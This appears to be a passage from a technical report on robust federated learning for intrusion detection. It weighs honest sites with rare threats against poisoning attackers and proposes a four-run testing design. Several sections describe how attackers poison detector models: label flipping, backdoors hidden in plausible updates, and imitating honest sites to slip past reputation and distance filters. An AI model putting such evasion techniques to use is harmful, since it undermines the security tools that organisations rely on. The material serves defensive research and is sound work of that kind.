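An unusual update may remain unexplained after every available check. The server's best response then depends on how likely the sender is to be malicious and how much harm each possible mistake would do.

### How often a flag is right

Take a federation of 100 sites, of which 5 are malicious, 8 are honest and have rare threats, and 87 are ordinary. Suppose a check flags 90 per cent of the malicious sites, 50 per cent of the honest sites with rare threats and 2 per cent of the ordinary ones.

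| Group | Sites | Expected flags | Share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 5 | 4.5 | 44% |
| Honest, with a rare threat | 8 | 4.0 | 39% |
| Ordinary | 87 | 1.7 | 17% |

The check catches nine attackers in ten, but only 44 per cent of the about ten sites it flags are malicious. A server that excluded every flagged site would also exclude half of the sites with rare threats.

Repeating the check in the next round mainly clears ordinary sites, which usually trigger it by chance. A site with a worm triggers it because of the worm, which is still there a round later. If the same malicious and rare-threat sites trigger the check again, they account for nearly all the remaining flags, and 53 per cent of those sites are malicious.

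That figure depends on the number of malicious sites, which the server has to guess. With one malicious site instead of five, it would be 18 per cent. It also depends on how well the attackers imitate honest sites. If the imitation is perfect, the check flags half of the malicious sites, just as it flags half of the honest sites with rare threats. The malicious share is then 38 per cent (5 in 13), the same as before the check.

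### When to accept

Let $p$ be the probability that the sender is malicious, $B$ the benefit of a true rare-threat update and $H$ the harm of a poisoned one. Accepting the update gains $(1-p)B$ on average and costs $pH$, while rejecting it changes nothing. The server should therefore accept when

$$p < \frac{B}{B+H}$$

The table applies this rule to three updates, using invented figures in hours of staff time. The scanner is a nuisance that probes many machines but never breaks into any.

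| What the update teaches | $B$ | $H$ | Accept if $p$ is below | At $p=0.53$ | At $p=0.18$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A worm is an attack | 200 | 40 | 0.83 | accept | accept |
| A nuisance scanner is an attack | 10 | 40 | 0.20 | reject | accept |
| A remote-administration tool is benign | 20 | 1,000 | 0.02 | reject | reject |

The reasons to doubt the two senders are equally strong, but at $p=0.53$ the server accepts the worm update and rejects the scanner update because missing a worm does far more harm than missing a scanner.

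$H$ must cover everything the new parameters might do, including anything the sender has not mentioned. An update that trains the detector to recognize a worm could also contain a backdoor. If that possibility raises $H$ from 40 to 400 hours, the threshold for the worm drops to 0.33, and the server should reject the update at $p=0.53$.

A compromise between accepting and excluding the update, such as accepting it at half weight, is useful only if it reduces the harm more than the benefit or gives the server time to learn more. If half weight halves both $B$ and $H$, the threshold stays the same, so an update that was not worth accepting in full is still not worth accepting.

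### Limits on length and weight

Limiting an update's length does reduce some kinds of harm more than the benefit. The server replaces each update with

$$\Delta_i \cdot \min\!\left(1,\; \frac{C}{\|\Delta_i\|}\right)$$

where $C$ is the maximum length, often the median length in that round. In the clustering example, the ordinary sites' updates had a length of 1.12 and site 7's had a length of 2.24. The limit halves site 7's update, so under plain averaging its worm step adds 0.1 per round instead of 0.2. Attackers who enlarge their updates lose most of the extra influence but, as in Wang and colleagues' test of such a cap, those who stay under the limit lose nothing.

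*FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) combines this limit with a reputation between 0 and 1 for each site. The reputation reflects how closely an update's direction matches the site's past updates, how far the update is from those of other sites, and how regularly the site takes part. Sites at or above a threshold, initially 0.5, get full weight, and sites below half the threshold get none. For sites in between, the weight is the reputation divided by the threshold, so a site with a reputation of 0.3 gets a weight of 0.6.

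A good round adds 0.05 to a site's reputation and a suspicious one subtracts 0.15, so a site loses reputation overall if the server flags it in more than a quarter of rounds. If the server flags honest sites with rare threats half the time, as in the 100-site example, and each round is independent of the last, those sites lose 0.05 per round on average and fall from the starting value of 0.5 to the exclusion line in about five rounds. The malicious sites, flagged 90 per cent of the time, reach it in about two. But an attacker who sends a poisoned update in only one round out of five gains reputation overall, even if the server flags every poisoned update.

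A site may also be unable to recover. In the pseudocode, a site whose reputation is below half the threshold loses another 0.15 each round. It can return only if its newly calculated scores replace the old reputation, and the description is unclear about how the two combine.

Younesi and colleagues tested FLARE on three image datasets with 100 sites. They removed its components in turn and found that soft exclusion, the graded weighting, mattered most. With 30 per cent of sites sending random noise, accuracy on small colour photographs was 85.1 per cent with it and 76.7 per cent without it. The system did much worse against ALIE, an attack in which colluding sites keep their updates within the normal spread of honest ones. They report 29.3 per cent on the photographs, in one place as accuracy and in another as the F1 score for detecting malicious sites, and it would be a poor result on either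 measure. They also say that FLARE doesn't penalise rare but valid updates, yet they list protecting users with rare but valid data as future work.

Sheikhi, Kostakos and Loven (2025), in *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation*, tested a similar method on network traffic. The server computes the geometric median of the sites' models and measures each model's distance from it. The weight factor $\phi_i$ is 1 up to a distance of 3, then falls in a straight line to 0 at a distance of 7. A reputation $r_i$ follows it with a delay,

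$$r_i \leftarrow \rho\, r_i + (1-\rho)\,\phi_i$$

where $\rho$ sets how long the server remembers past behaviour. The site's final weight is proportional to $r_i\phi_i$.

If site 7 stays at a distance of 5, its weight factor is 0.5 and its reputation settles at 0.5, so it has a quarter of an ordinary site's weight. At a distance of 7, it has no weight, however good its record. Once its model is close to the others again, its reputation regains half of the loss in about seven rounds if $\rho=0.9$.

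With seven of the ten sites malicious, the method reached 98.66 per cent accuracy on traffic from a 5G test network and 96.60 per cent on NF-CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Bulyan, the next best, reached 96.15 and 88.73 per cent. A geometric median cannot withstand a majority that colludes effectively, so these attackers' updates were probably too scattered to pull it in one direction.

The most relevant result for site 7 comes from a test of more lenient settings, which would have helped an honest site with a worm but reduced overall accuracy. When Sheikhi and colleagues raised the distance at which a site loses all its weight from 7 to 10, accuracy on the 5G data fell to 94.57 per cent. At 20, it was 72.60 per cent. They attribute the drop to excessive penalties for honest sites, but a larger cut-off gives distant updates more weight, so the likelier cause is that poisoned updates had more influence.

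The study can't show what happened to rare threats because its experiments merged all attacks into a single label. The listed 5G training data includes only 26 records of password guessing and ten of device spoofing. The paper also describes all nine comparisons with other methods as significant at the 0.05 level, but six of the listed p-values are higher than that.

### Waiting for other sites

The server could instead hold site 7's update until $f+1$ sites have reported the same threat, the smallest number that guarantees at least one of them is honest. This proposal is based on the counting argument, and the figures below only illustrate it.

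With $f=2$, the server needs two more reports. Suppose the worm reaches each of the other nine sites after 20 weeks on average, independently of the rest. It will then reach the second of them after about 4.7 weeks. If the average is two weeks instead, the wait is a little over three days. Either way, two more sites are infected before the server issues a warning, so seven sites benefit from it instead of nine. The real delay and number of infections are probably higher, because the shared model doesn't yet detect the worm and some infected sites won't notice it.

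An intrusion aimed only at site 7 might never get a second report, but then the other sites lose nothing by waiting. Waiting does the most harm when a threat will reach many sites and few of them can recognise it without help.

Three matching reports also don't prove that the three updates are safe. Two could come from attackers who report a real worm and add a backdoor to their updates. A trimmed mean that drops two values at each end would remove a change that only those two sites made, but it might also remove the changes that help the model detect the worm.

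### A second detector that only adds alerts

While it waits, the server could leave the shared model unchanged and send site 7's model to the other sites as a second detector. The second detector could add low-priority alerts but not cancel the shared model's, so a poisoned one could waste analysts' time but not hide an intrusion. This is another reasoned proposal, and unlike a reduced weight, it changes the balance between benefit and harm.

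For the worm update that might contain a backdoor, $B=200$, $H=400$ and $p=0.53$, so accepting it in full loses 118 hours on average and accepting it at half weight loses 59. Suppose the second detector saves only 150 hours if the worm is real, because analysts ignore some low-priority alerts, and wastes 40 hours if it isn't. The second detector then gains 49 hours on average.

The main drawback is false alarms. If the detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary traffic, a site with 100,000 flows a day gets about 1,000 extra alerts daily. Each site would need a daily limit, such as the 20 highest-scoring alerts, and a rule for switching the detector off after too many mistakes. A tight limit could also exclude alerts about the worm's traffic. Sending out the model also lets the other members study it, as in cross-evaluation.

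If an analyst at site 3 investigates an alert and finds the worm, the server gets its second report without waiting for site 3 to discover the infection on its own. The method doesn't help the IT support firm, though, because the firm wants other detectors to raise fewer alerts.

### Personal models

The support firm could use a personal model that differs from everyone else's. Ditto, which Li, Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains a shared model $w^*$ and also gives each site a model $v_i$ of its own. Site $i$ chooses the $v_i$ that minimises

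$$L_i(v_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|v_i - w^*\|^2$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on the site's own data. With $\lambda=0$ the site ignores the federation, and with a very large $\lambda$ it uses almost exactly the shared model.

Suppose the server has rejected site 7's updates, so the shared worm parameter is 0. Site 7's loss is $(v-1)^2/2$, which is lowest when its personal model fully recognises the worm. The best personal value is

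$$v = \frac{1+\lambda w^*}{1+\lambda}$$

or 0.91 with $\lambda=0.1$ and 0.5 with $\lambda=1$. Site 7 can therefore detect its own worm even though the server distrusts it. At an ordinary site with no traffic like the worm's, the loss doesn't depend on this parameter at all, so the penalty sets $v$ to the shared value of 0. That site has learned nothing about the worm.

Poisoning also affects sites unevenly, because a personal model protects a site only where the site's own data can correct the shared model. If attackers push the shared parameter to −5, site 7's personal value with $\lambda=0.1$ is still 0.45, because its own data pull it upward. The ordinary sites' values move to −5 with the shared model.

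Fernandes (2025) tested another form of personalisation in a master's thesis at the University of Lisbon, *Robust Context-Aware Intrusion Detection Systems through Personalised Federated Learning*. Each site kept its own output layers and retrained the rest of the network. The federation had 25 sites and no permanent server, and five sites with good reputations combined the models. The traffic came from the Kitsune dataset, which includes nine attacks on networks of cameras and other connected devices.

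When the detector had to distinguish all nine attacks and normal traffic, average accuracy ended at about 80 per cent with personalisation and 70 per cent without it. The personalised version reached 60 per cent within 25 rounds, while the other needed nearly 80 rounds. Because these scores are averages across the sites' own models, they show that personalisation helped sites with their own mix of traffic, but not that any site learned to detect an attack it had never seen. Fernandes spread random mixtures of the attacks across the sites and did not reserve any attack for a single site.

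The thesis also tested a reputation system with about five faulty sites. Without the reputation system, average accuracy fell below 60 per cent in the final rounds. The faulty sites never trained and kept sending their initial models, which is much easier to notice than careful poisoning. Fernandes warns that a high reputation threshold may limit the system's ability to recognise new attacks, and leaves the study of attacks that first appear during training to future work.

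### Asking for outside evidence

The server may need more evidence than the update contains to teach the other nine sites safely. It could ask site 7 for a packet capture, which records the full contents of network messages, or for a copy of the worm to run in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records what a program does.

An attacker can generate suspicious traffic in a laboratory and submit a capture of it. Running the submitted program in a sandbox gives stronger evidence, because a program that spreads is a worm whoever sent it. The server still has to test the update on the recorded traffic, because a malicious site could send a real worm together with a backdoored update. A run in which the program does not spread proves less, because some malware stays inactive when it detects a sandbox.

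The request conflicts with the reason for forming the federation. A packet capture can contain passwords, customer records and the layout of an internal network, and even a malware sample alone reveals that site 7 has had an intrusion. Site 7 could remove names and addresses, but this would make the capture harder to verify. An outside body, such as a national incident-response team, could examine the evidence and tell the server only whether the threat is real, but the site would have to trust that body with its data.

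The decision rule roughly shows when a request is worthwhile. With conclusive evidence, the server would accept only genuine updates and gain $(1-p)B$ on average. For the worm update that might contain a backdoor, that is 94 hours, compared with zero for rejecting it without the evidence. For the nuisance scanner, it is less than five hours, which hardly justifies asking for confidential data.

Refusal is only weak evidence of malice, because an honest site may have legal reasons to refuse. Suppose 90 per cent of malicious sites and 30 per cent of honest ones refuse. A refusal then raises $p$ from 0.53 to 0.77, still below the 0.83 threshold for a worm update whose only possible harm is false alarms. Like the proposals to wait and to run a second detector, this argument uses assumed numbers and has no experimental support.

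A written description of the threat would reveal much less than a capture. *Tri-LLM Cooperative Federated Zero-Shot Intrusion Detection with Semantic Disagreement and Trust-Aware Aggregation* (Jamshidi, Abdul-Wahab and colleagues, 2026) uses descriptions in training, but for a different purpose. Each category of attack has texts covering the attacker's aims, the visible symptoms and the way the attack unfolds. Three language models convert these texts into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning. The average of the three vectors is the target for that category, and the sites train a shared model to map the category's traffic close to it. The model can then compare unfamiliar traffic with the description of an attack for which it has no labelled examples.

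The descriptions give the model a target, but they are not evidence that an attack took place. A malicious site could describe an invented worm as convincingly as site 7 describes a real one. The server gives more weight to sites that report lower training losses, so a site can gain influence by lying about its results, as with AntiFLipper. Jamshidi and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes honest reporting and does not guarantee protection against Byzantine sites.

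They report 82.8 per cent accuracy on unseen attacks but do not name the dataset, and some of their measurements are impossible as described. They give the average cosine similarity for correct predictions as 1.47, but cosine similarity cannot exceed 1. They give the average distance between the three language models' vectors as about 0.001, but the vector lengths they report differ so much that this distance would have to be at least 0.1. The accuracy figure is therefore weak evidence of how well descriptions could replace examples of a rare threat.

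## Testing whether a defence keeps rare threats

A server's operator needs to know how often the server's check flags honest sites with rare threats to decide what to do with a flagged update. The operator can't measure this rate in normal operation, because they don't know which flagged sites are honest. A tester can measure it by dividing a public dataset among simulated sites and choosing which ones are malicious.

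### Four runs of one federation

Suppose the simulation has eight honest sites, numbered 1 to 8. The tester picks one attack class, here the worm, and removes it from the training data of every site except site 7. Some worm flows stay aside for the final test. The tester then trains the federation four times:

- **Baseline:** site 7 has no worm data either, and nobody attacks.
- **Worm only:** site 7 has its worm data, and nobody attacks.
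- **Attack only:** site 7 has no worm data, and malicious sites 9 and 10 join.
- **Worm and attack:** site 7 has its worm data, and sites 9 and 10 join.

In this example, the malicious sites label the traffic of a harmless inventory program as a worm. The attack success rate is the share of that program's flows that the shared model flags.

The tester compares the defence with plain averaging and with an ideal filter, which discards every update from a malicious site and averages the rest. Because the attackers join as extra sites, the ideal filter produces the same model as plain averaging without the attackers, as long as both start from the same random seed. It therefore needs no extra training. The numbers below are invented percentages.

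| Run | Rule | Worm recall | Site 7's updates rejected | Other honest updates rejected | Attack success | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Plain average | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| | Defence | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Worm only | Plain average | 85 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| | Defence | 30 | 70 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Attack only | Plain average | 2 | 0 | 0 | 78 | 0.9 |
| | Ideal filter | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
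| | Defence | 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Worm and attack | Plain average | 80 | 0 | 0 | 76 | 1.0 |
| | Ideal filter | 85 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| | Defence | 12 | 90 | 4 | 7 | 0.5 |

A study limited to the attack-only version would report an excellent defence, one that cuts attack success from 78 to 6 per cent and rejects few honest updates. When the worm is present, the same defence lowers worm recall from 85 to 12 per cent. Of those 73 percentage points, 55 are lost even when nobody attacks.

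The baseline shows whether the model needs site 7 to detect worms. If it caught 80 per cent of worm flows without worm data, perhaps because they resemble scans, high recall in the other runs would be weak evidence that site 7 contributed. Site 7's rejection rate needs its own column because the overall rate can hide it. In the last run, the rate is 90 per cent at site 7 but only about 15 per cent across all eight honest sites.

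Some defences reduce an update's weight without rejecting it, so the tester needs a cut-off, such as counting an update as rejected if its weight falls below a tenth of an equal share. The coordinate-wise median gives sites no weights, so the tester has to judge it by comparing worm recall with and without site 7's data. If the server picks sites at random, the rejection rate should cover only the rounds in which site 7 took part. In Doriguzzi-Corin and colleagues' experiment, random selection included the WebDDoS site in 48 per cent of rounds.

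The test also needs a threat that plain averaging can learn. WebDDoS would be a poor choice in that federation because plain averaging detected none of it, so a filter could not lower its recall any further. To make a rare threat learnable, the tester could give the rare site more data or use a training method such as FLAD in every run. Scoring site 7's own model before aggregation helps locate a failure. If that model also misses the worm, the failure comes from too little data at the site, not from the defence.

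Finally, the test should introduce site 7's worm data partway through training, once the shared model has settled, because a defence that tracks each site's history may react to the sudden change.

### What each way of splitting the data can test

Gad, Fadlullah and Fouda (2025), in *A Robust Federated Learning Approach for Combating Attacks Against IoT Systems*, showed how much the division of data among sites matters even when no site is malicious. They trained detectors on CICIoT2023, a collection of internet-connected device traffic that includes 33 attacks in seven categories. In one test, five sites received the same mix of attacks. In the other, seven sites each received benign traffic and one category of attack.

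| Algorithm | Accuracy, same mix | Accuracy, one category per site |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 86.3% | 28.9% |
| FedProx, best setting | 93.3% | 71.9% |
| SCAFFOLD | 96.2% | 18.8% |

SCAFFOLD went from first place to last. However, the number of sites also changed between the tests, and Gad and colleagues question their own SCAFFOLD result on the even split because the loss was zero throughout. FedAvg's drop is still too large to ignore. On a similar split, Doriguzzi-Corin and colleagues found that FedProx did worse than FedAvg, so the ranking depends on more than the split.

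Tory and colleagues used an even split to measure how much damage attackers or privacy noise do when the honest sites agree. Such a split cannot test how a defence treats an honest site that differs from the rest.

Many studies use a Dirichlet split, which makes the sites uneven at random. For each class of traffic, the tester draws shares $q_1, \dots, q_n$ for the $n$ sites. The shares add up to one, and their probability density is proportional to

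$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} q_i^{\alpha-1}$$

A large $\alpha$ makes the shares nearly equal, and a small one gives most of a class to a few sites.

An equivalent procedure assigns the flows one at a time. If $m$ flows of a class are already assigned and site $i$ has $m_i$ of them, the next one goes to site $i$ with probability

$$\frac{m_i+\alpha}{m+n\alpha}$$

When five worm flows are divided among ten sites with $\alpha=0.1$, the first can go to any site and the second joins it with probability 1.1/2, or 0.55. If the flows stay together, the third joins with probability 0.70, the fourth with 0.775 and the fifth with 0.82. The product of these probabilities is 0.24, so all five flows land at one site in about a quarter of draws. A tiny class can therefore become a single-site threat by chance, and nobody will notice unless the study records where each class went.

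This rarely happens to larger classes. The table gives the figures for ten sites.

| $\alpha$ | Chance that two flows of a class share a site | Chance that one site gets over 99% of a class |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | practically zero |
| 1 | 18% | practically zero |
| 0.1 | 55% | 1.7% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 66% |

With 100 sites, as in the FedSecure tests, the last figure is practically zero at $\alpha=0.1$ as well. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.01 also fails to recreate site 7's situation, because it concentrates every class, including benign traffic if the tester splits that the same way, and so leaves no ordinary sites for site 7 to differ from. A Dirichlet split can show how well a defence copes with generally uneven data, on average across many kinds of site.

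In the RADAR experiments, each group of sites has its own dataset. This setup tests whether a defence can handle several different networks, but not how it treats a site unlike any other.

Giving every site its own attack tests whether a training method can learn threats that each appear at only one site. But it also makes every honest site unusual, which favours a defence like FoolsGold and leaves FLAME without a majority of similar sites. Testing whether a defence mistakes a lone honest site for an attacker requires giving one threat class to a single site and keeping the others ordinary.

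### Checking that the attack works

A defence can look good because the attack was weak. In *Federated Learning Under Attack*, Nowroozi, Haider and colleagues (2025) poisoned one site in ten on two families of intrusion data and found that flipping labels did not significantly affect the server's accuracy. A defence that did nothing would also seem to stop label flipping there. The plain-average row of the attack-only run helps avoid this mistake because it shows how much damage the attack does without a defence.

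In *Systematic Analysis of Label-flipping Attacks against Federated Learning*, Lavaur, Busnel and Autrel (2024) found that label flipping can significantly damage federated intrusion detectors, especially when it targets particular classes. The damage depended on the attack's parameters and the dataset's characteristics. In their later journal study, *Investigating the Impact of Label-flipping Attacks against Federated Learning* (2025), the effects ranged from severe to highly mitigated, depending on the dataset and on hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate). They also found that mitigating the attacks is not straightforward when the sites' data differ.

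Lavaur and colleagues recommend ways to evaluate federated detectors and provide tools for repeating their analysis with other models and datasets, so that researchers can compare countermeasures on equal terms. Their results suggest that testing one attack setting on one dataset cannot show that a defence works, or even that it is needed. The four runs should therefore cover several settings, including at least one where plain averaging clearly fails.

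Following an earlier survey, Busnel and Lavaur describe an attack by when it happens, what it targets, which component it poisons and how often. The attack in the example happens during training, targets one class, poisons the labels and continues in every round. Frequency can matter a lot because attackers may slowly raise the share of poisoned data to draw the model away from its starting point. In a 2024 thesis, Merzouk measured how four attack parameters change the effectiveness and stealthiness of poisoning in federated intrusion detection. A tester needs to measure both effectiveness and stealthiness because the most effective attack may be the easiest to filter out.

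### An attacker who knows the defence

Real attackers can read published papers, and an attacker inside a federation may know its rules. Simulated attackers should therefore know which defence the server uses and choose the most damaging update they expect to get past the defence. They may use their own data and the shared models they receive, but not other sites' private data, unless the tester is studying a worst case.

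The most useful attacker for this test imitates site 7. It trains on ordinary traffic as site 7 does, adds a false threat of about the same size as the real worm, and follows the training protocol. An attacker that sends random noise is easy to distinguish from site 7, so a test with only that attacker barely measures whether a defence can tell an honest but unusual site from a malicious one.

The tester should then compare the defence's rejection rates for site 7 and the imitators. In the invented table, the defence rejected 90 per cent of site 7's updates in the last run. If it also rejected 90 per cent of the imitators' updates, it did not distinguish between them, and the low attack success rate came entirely from rejecting unusual sites. Changing the defence's threshold would raise or lower both rates together. A defence with outside evidence, such as verified worm samples, might do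 better, rejecting 20 per cent of site 7's updates and 80 per cent of the imitators'.

If the tester tunes the attack and the defence on the same runs that provide the final results, both may fit the peculiarities of those runs. Testing with new random seeds and a threat not used in tuning gives a fairer result.

### Five worms are too few

Rare threats tend to have few test samples. With $m$ independent samples and an observed recall of $\hat p$, the 95 per cent Wilson interval for the true recall is

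$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2m} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{m}+\dfrac{z^2}{4m^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{m}}, \qquad z=1.96$$

Unlike the simplest textbook interval, the Wilson interval works reasonably well for small samples and stays between zero and one. In Tory and colleagues' study, the strictest privacy setting gave one detection in five for worms. The interval for that result runs from about 4 to 62 per cent, so the true recall could have been very poor or fairly good. With 20 detections in 100, the interval narrows to between 13 and 29 per cent.

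Comparing two models takes more samples. Suppose recall is $p_1$ under the ideal filter and $p_2$ under the defence, and the tester wants an 80 per cent chance of finding the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If each model has its own test samples, each needs about

$$m = \frac{7.85\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

| Fall in recall | Worm samples for each model |
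|---|---|
| 90% to 85% | 683 |
| 90% to 80% | 197 |
| 90% to 70% | 59 |
| 90% to 50% | 17 |

The last figure is rough because the formula is an approximation for larger samples. If both models classify the same flows, the tester can compare their results flow by flow, which usually takes fewer samples. But the flows must be reasonably independent. A thousand nearly identical flows from one infected machine provide little more evidence than a single flow. Flows from separate infections, ideally on separate networks, provide more evidence.

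Adding test samples doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. If worm recall has a standard deviation of $s$ percentage points between runs, detecting a fall of $d$ points takes about $15.7\,(s/d)^2$ runs per rule. With $s=10$, detecting a 10-point fall takes about 16 runs per rule. For a 20-point fall the formula gives four, though six would be safer because the tester has to estimate $s$ from the same few runs. Using the same seeds for both rules can reduce the number of runs needed.

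Occasional collapses, like the one Rey and colleagues saw with the median, take far more runs to find. If a defence collapses in one run out of 20 on average, there is a 60 per cent chance that ten runs will include no collapse. It takes 59 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Doriguzzi-Corin and colleagues ran each algorithm ten times, which is more than in many studies.

The tester should also repeat the procedure with several threats, because results can differ greatly between threats, as they did for Syn and WebDDoS. Five threats, four runs, two rules and 16 seeds come to 640 trainings. These would take about 85 hours of computing at about eight minutes each, the time FedAvg took in Doriguzzi-Corin and colleagues' experiment. A slower defence or a larger model would take longer, but most research groups could run such a test.

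### Faults in the data

Errors in the dataset can spoil even a well-designed test. Some studies still use KDD Cup 1999, although Tavallaee and colleagues found in 2009 that about 78 per cent of its training records and 75 per cent of its test records were duplicates. If copies of one record appear in both training and test data, a model can score well by memorising them.

Newer datasets have problems too. In 2021, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen found faults in how the makers of CICIDS2017 generated traffic, assembled packets into flows, computed features and assigned labels. Their corrections changed more than 20 per cent of the original traffic records. Wrong labels are especially damaging to the four-run test because mislabelled worm flows may remain at sites that are supposed to have none.

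Overlapping classes cause the same difficulty. CICIoT2023 lists TCP and UDP floods under both denial of service and distributed denial of service. If a tester gives the distributed category only to site 7, other sites may still hold very similar traffic. The seven sites in Gad and colleagues' test were therefore probably less distinct than their labels suggest. Before the first run, the tester should check the other sites' data for close matches to the withheld class.

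Differences in equipment can inflate measured recall. Atif and Ali noted a time-to-live fingerprint in UNSW-NB15. Because of it, the model might learn from site 7's update to recognise a laboratory machine, which would count as detecting the worm in the final test. Removing such features helps, and so does testing on a recording of the same threat from another network.

A test also needs realistic benign traffic. In CIC-DDoS2019, the dataset Doriguzzi-Corin and colleagues used, the benign traffic comes from models of typical web browsing, remote shell access, file transfer and email. A company's network also carries traffic from vulnerability scanners, inventory programs and backups, which is the benign traffic most likely to resemble an attack. A test without it will probably underestimate false positives, and it gives the tester no realistic material for a false threat. Muallem and colleagues,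 citing Arp and colleagues, make the broader point that benchmarks tend to be cleaner and change less over time than real networks.

Even a good dataset may contain threats that a detector cannot learn well. Gad and colleagues trained a neural network on pooled CICIoT2023 data with 34 classes and got 98.6 per cent accuracy but only 73.2 per cent recall. The tester should therefore also train a single model on the pooled data, to see how much of a threat's low recall comes from the data and how much from federation.

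### Designs used so far

The table compares twelve federated studies on security data. Two of them deliberately gave each honest site an attack class of its own, but neither included malicious sites. In Bertoli and colleagues' four networks, some attacks probably also appeared at only one site, though the researchers did not set out to test them. None of the twelve studies ran all four versions of the test.

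| Study | Split | Honest site with a unique class | Honest rejections counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rey and colleagues | One device per site | No | No |
| Bertoli and colleagues | One dataset per site | Probably, but not tested separately | No filter |
| Lavaur and colleagues (RADAR) | One dataset per group of sites | No | Weights shown for one group |
| Doriguzzi-Corin and colleagues | One attack per site | Yes, at all 13 sites | For DAFL only |
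| Gad and colleagues | Even, and one category per site | Yes, though categories overlap | No filter |
| Sameera and colleagues (WeiDetect) | Random share of each class | No | No |
| Tory and colleagues | Even | No | No |
| Alkazaz (FedSecure) | Dirichlet | No | No |
| García-Sáez and colleagues | Dirichlet | No | No rejections to count |
| Soomro and colleagues (SecureDyn-FL) | Several, including benign-only and attack-only sites | No | Only in curves |
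| Tusar and Sazid (RepGuard) | Uneven, ten sites | None reported | No |
| Muallem and colleagues (BRFID) | 60% of each attack at one main site, the rest shared | No | No filter |
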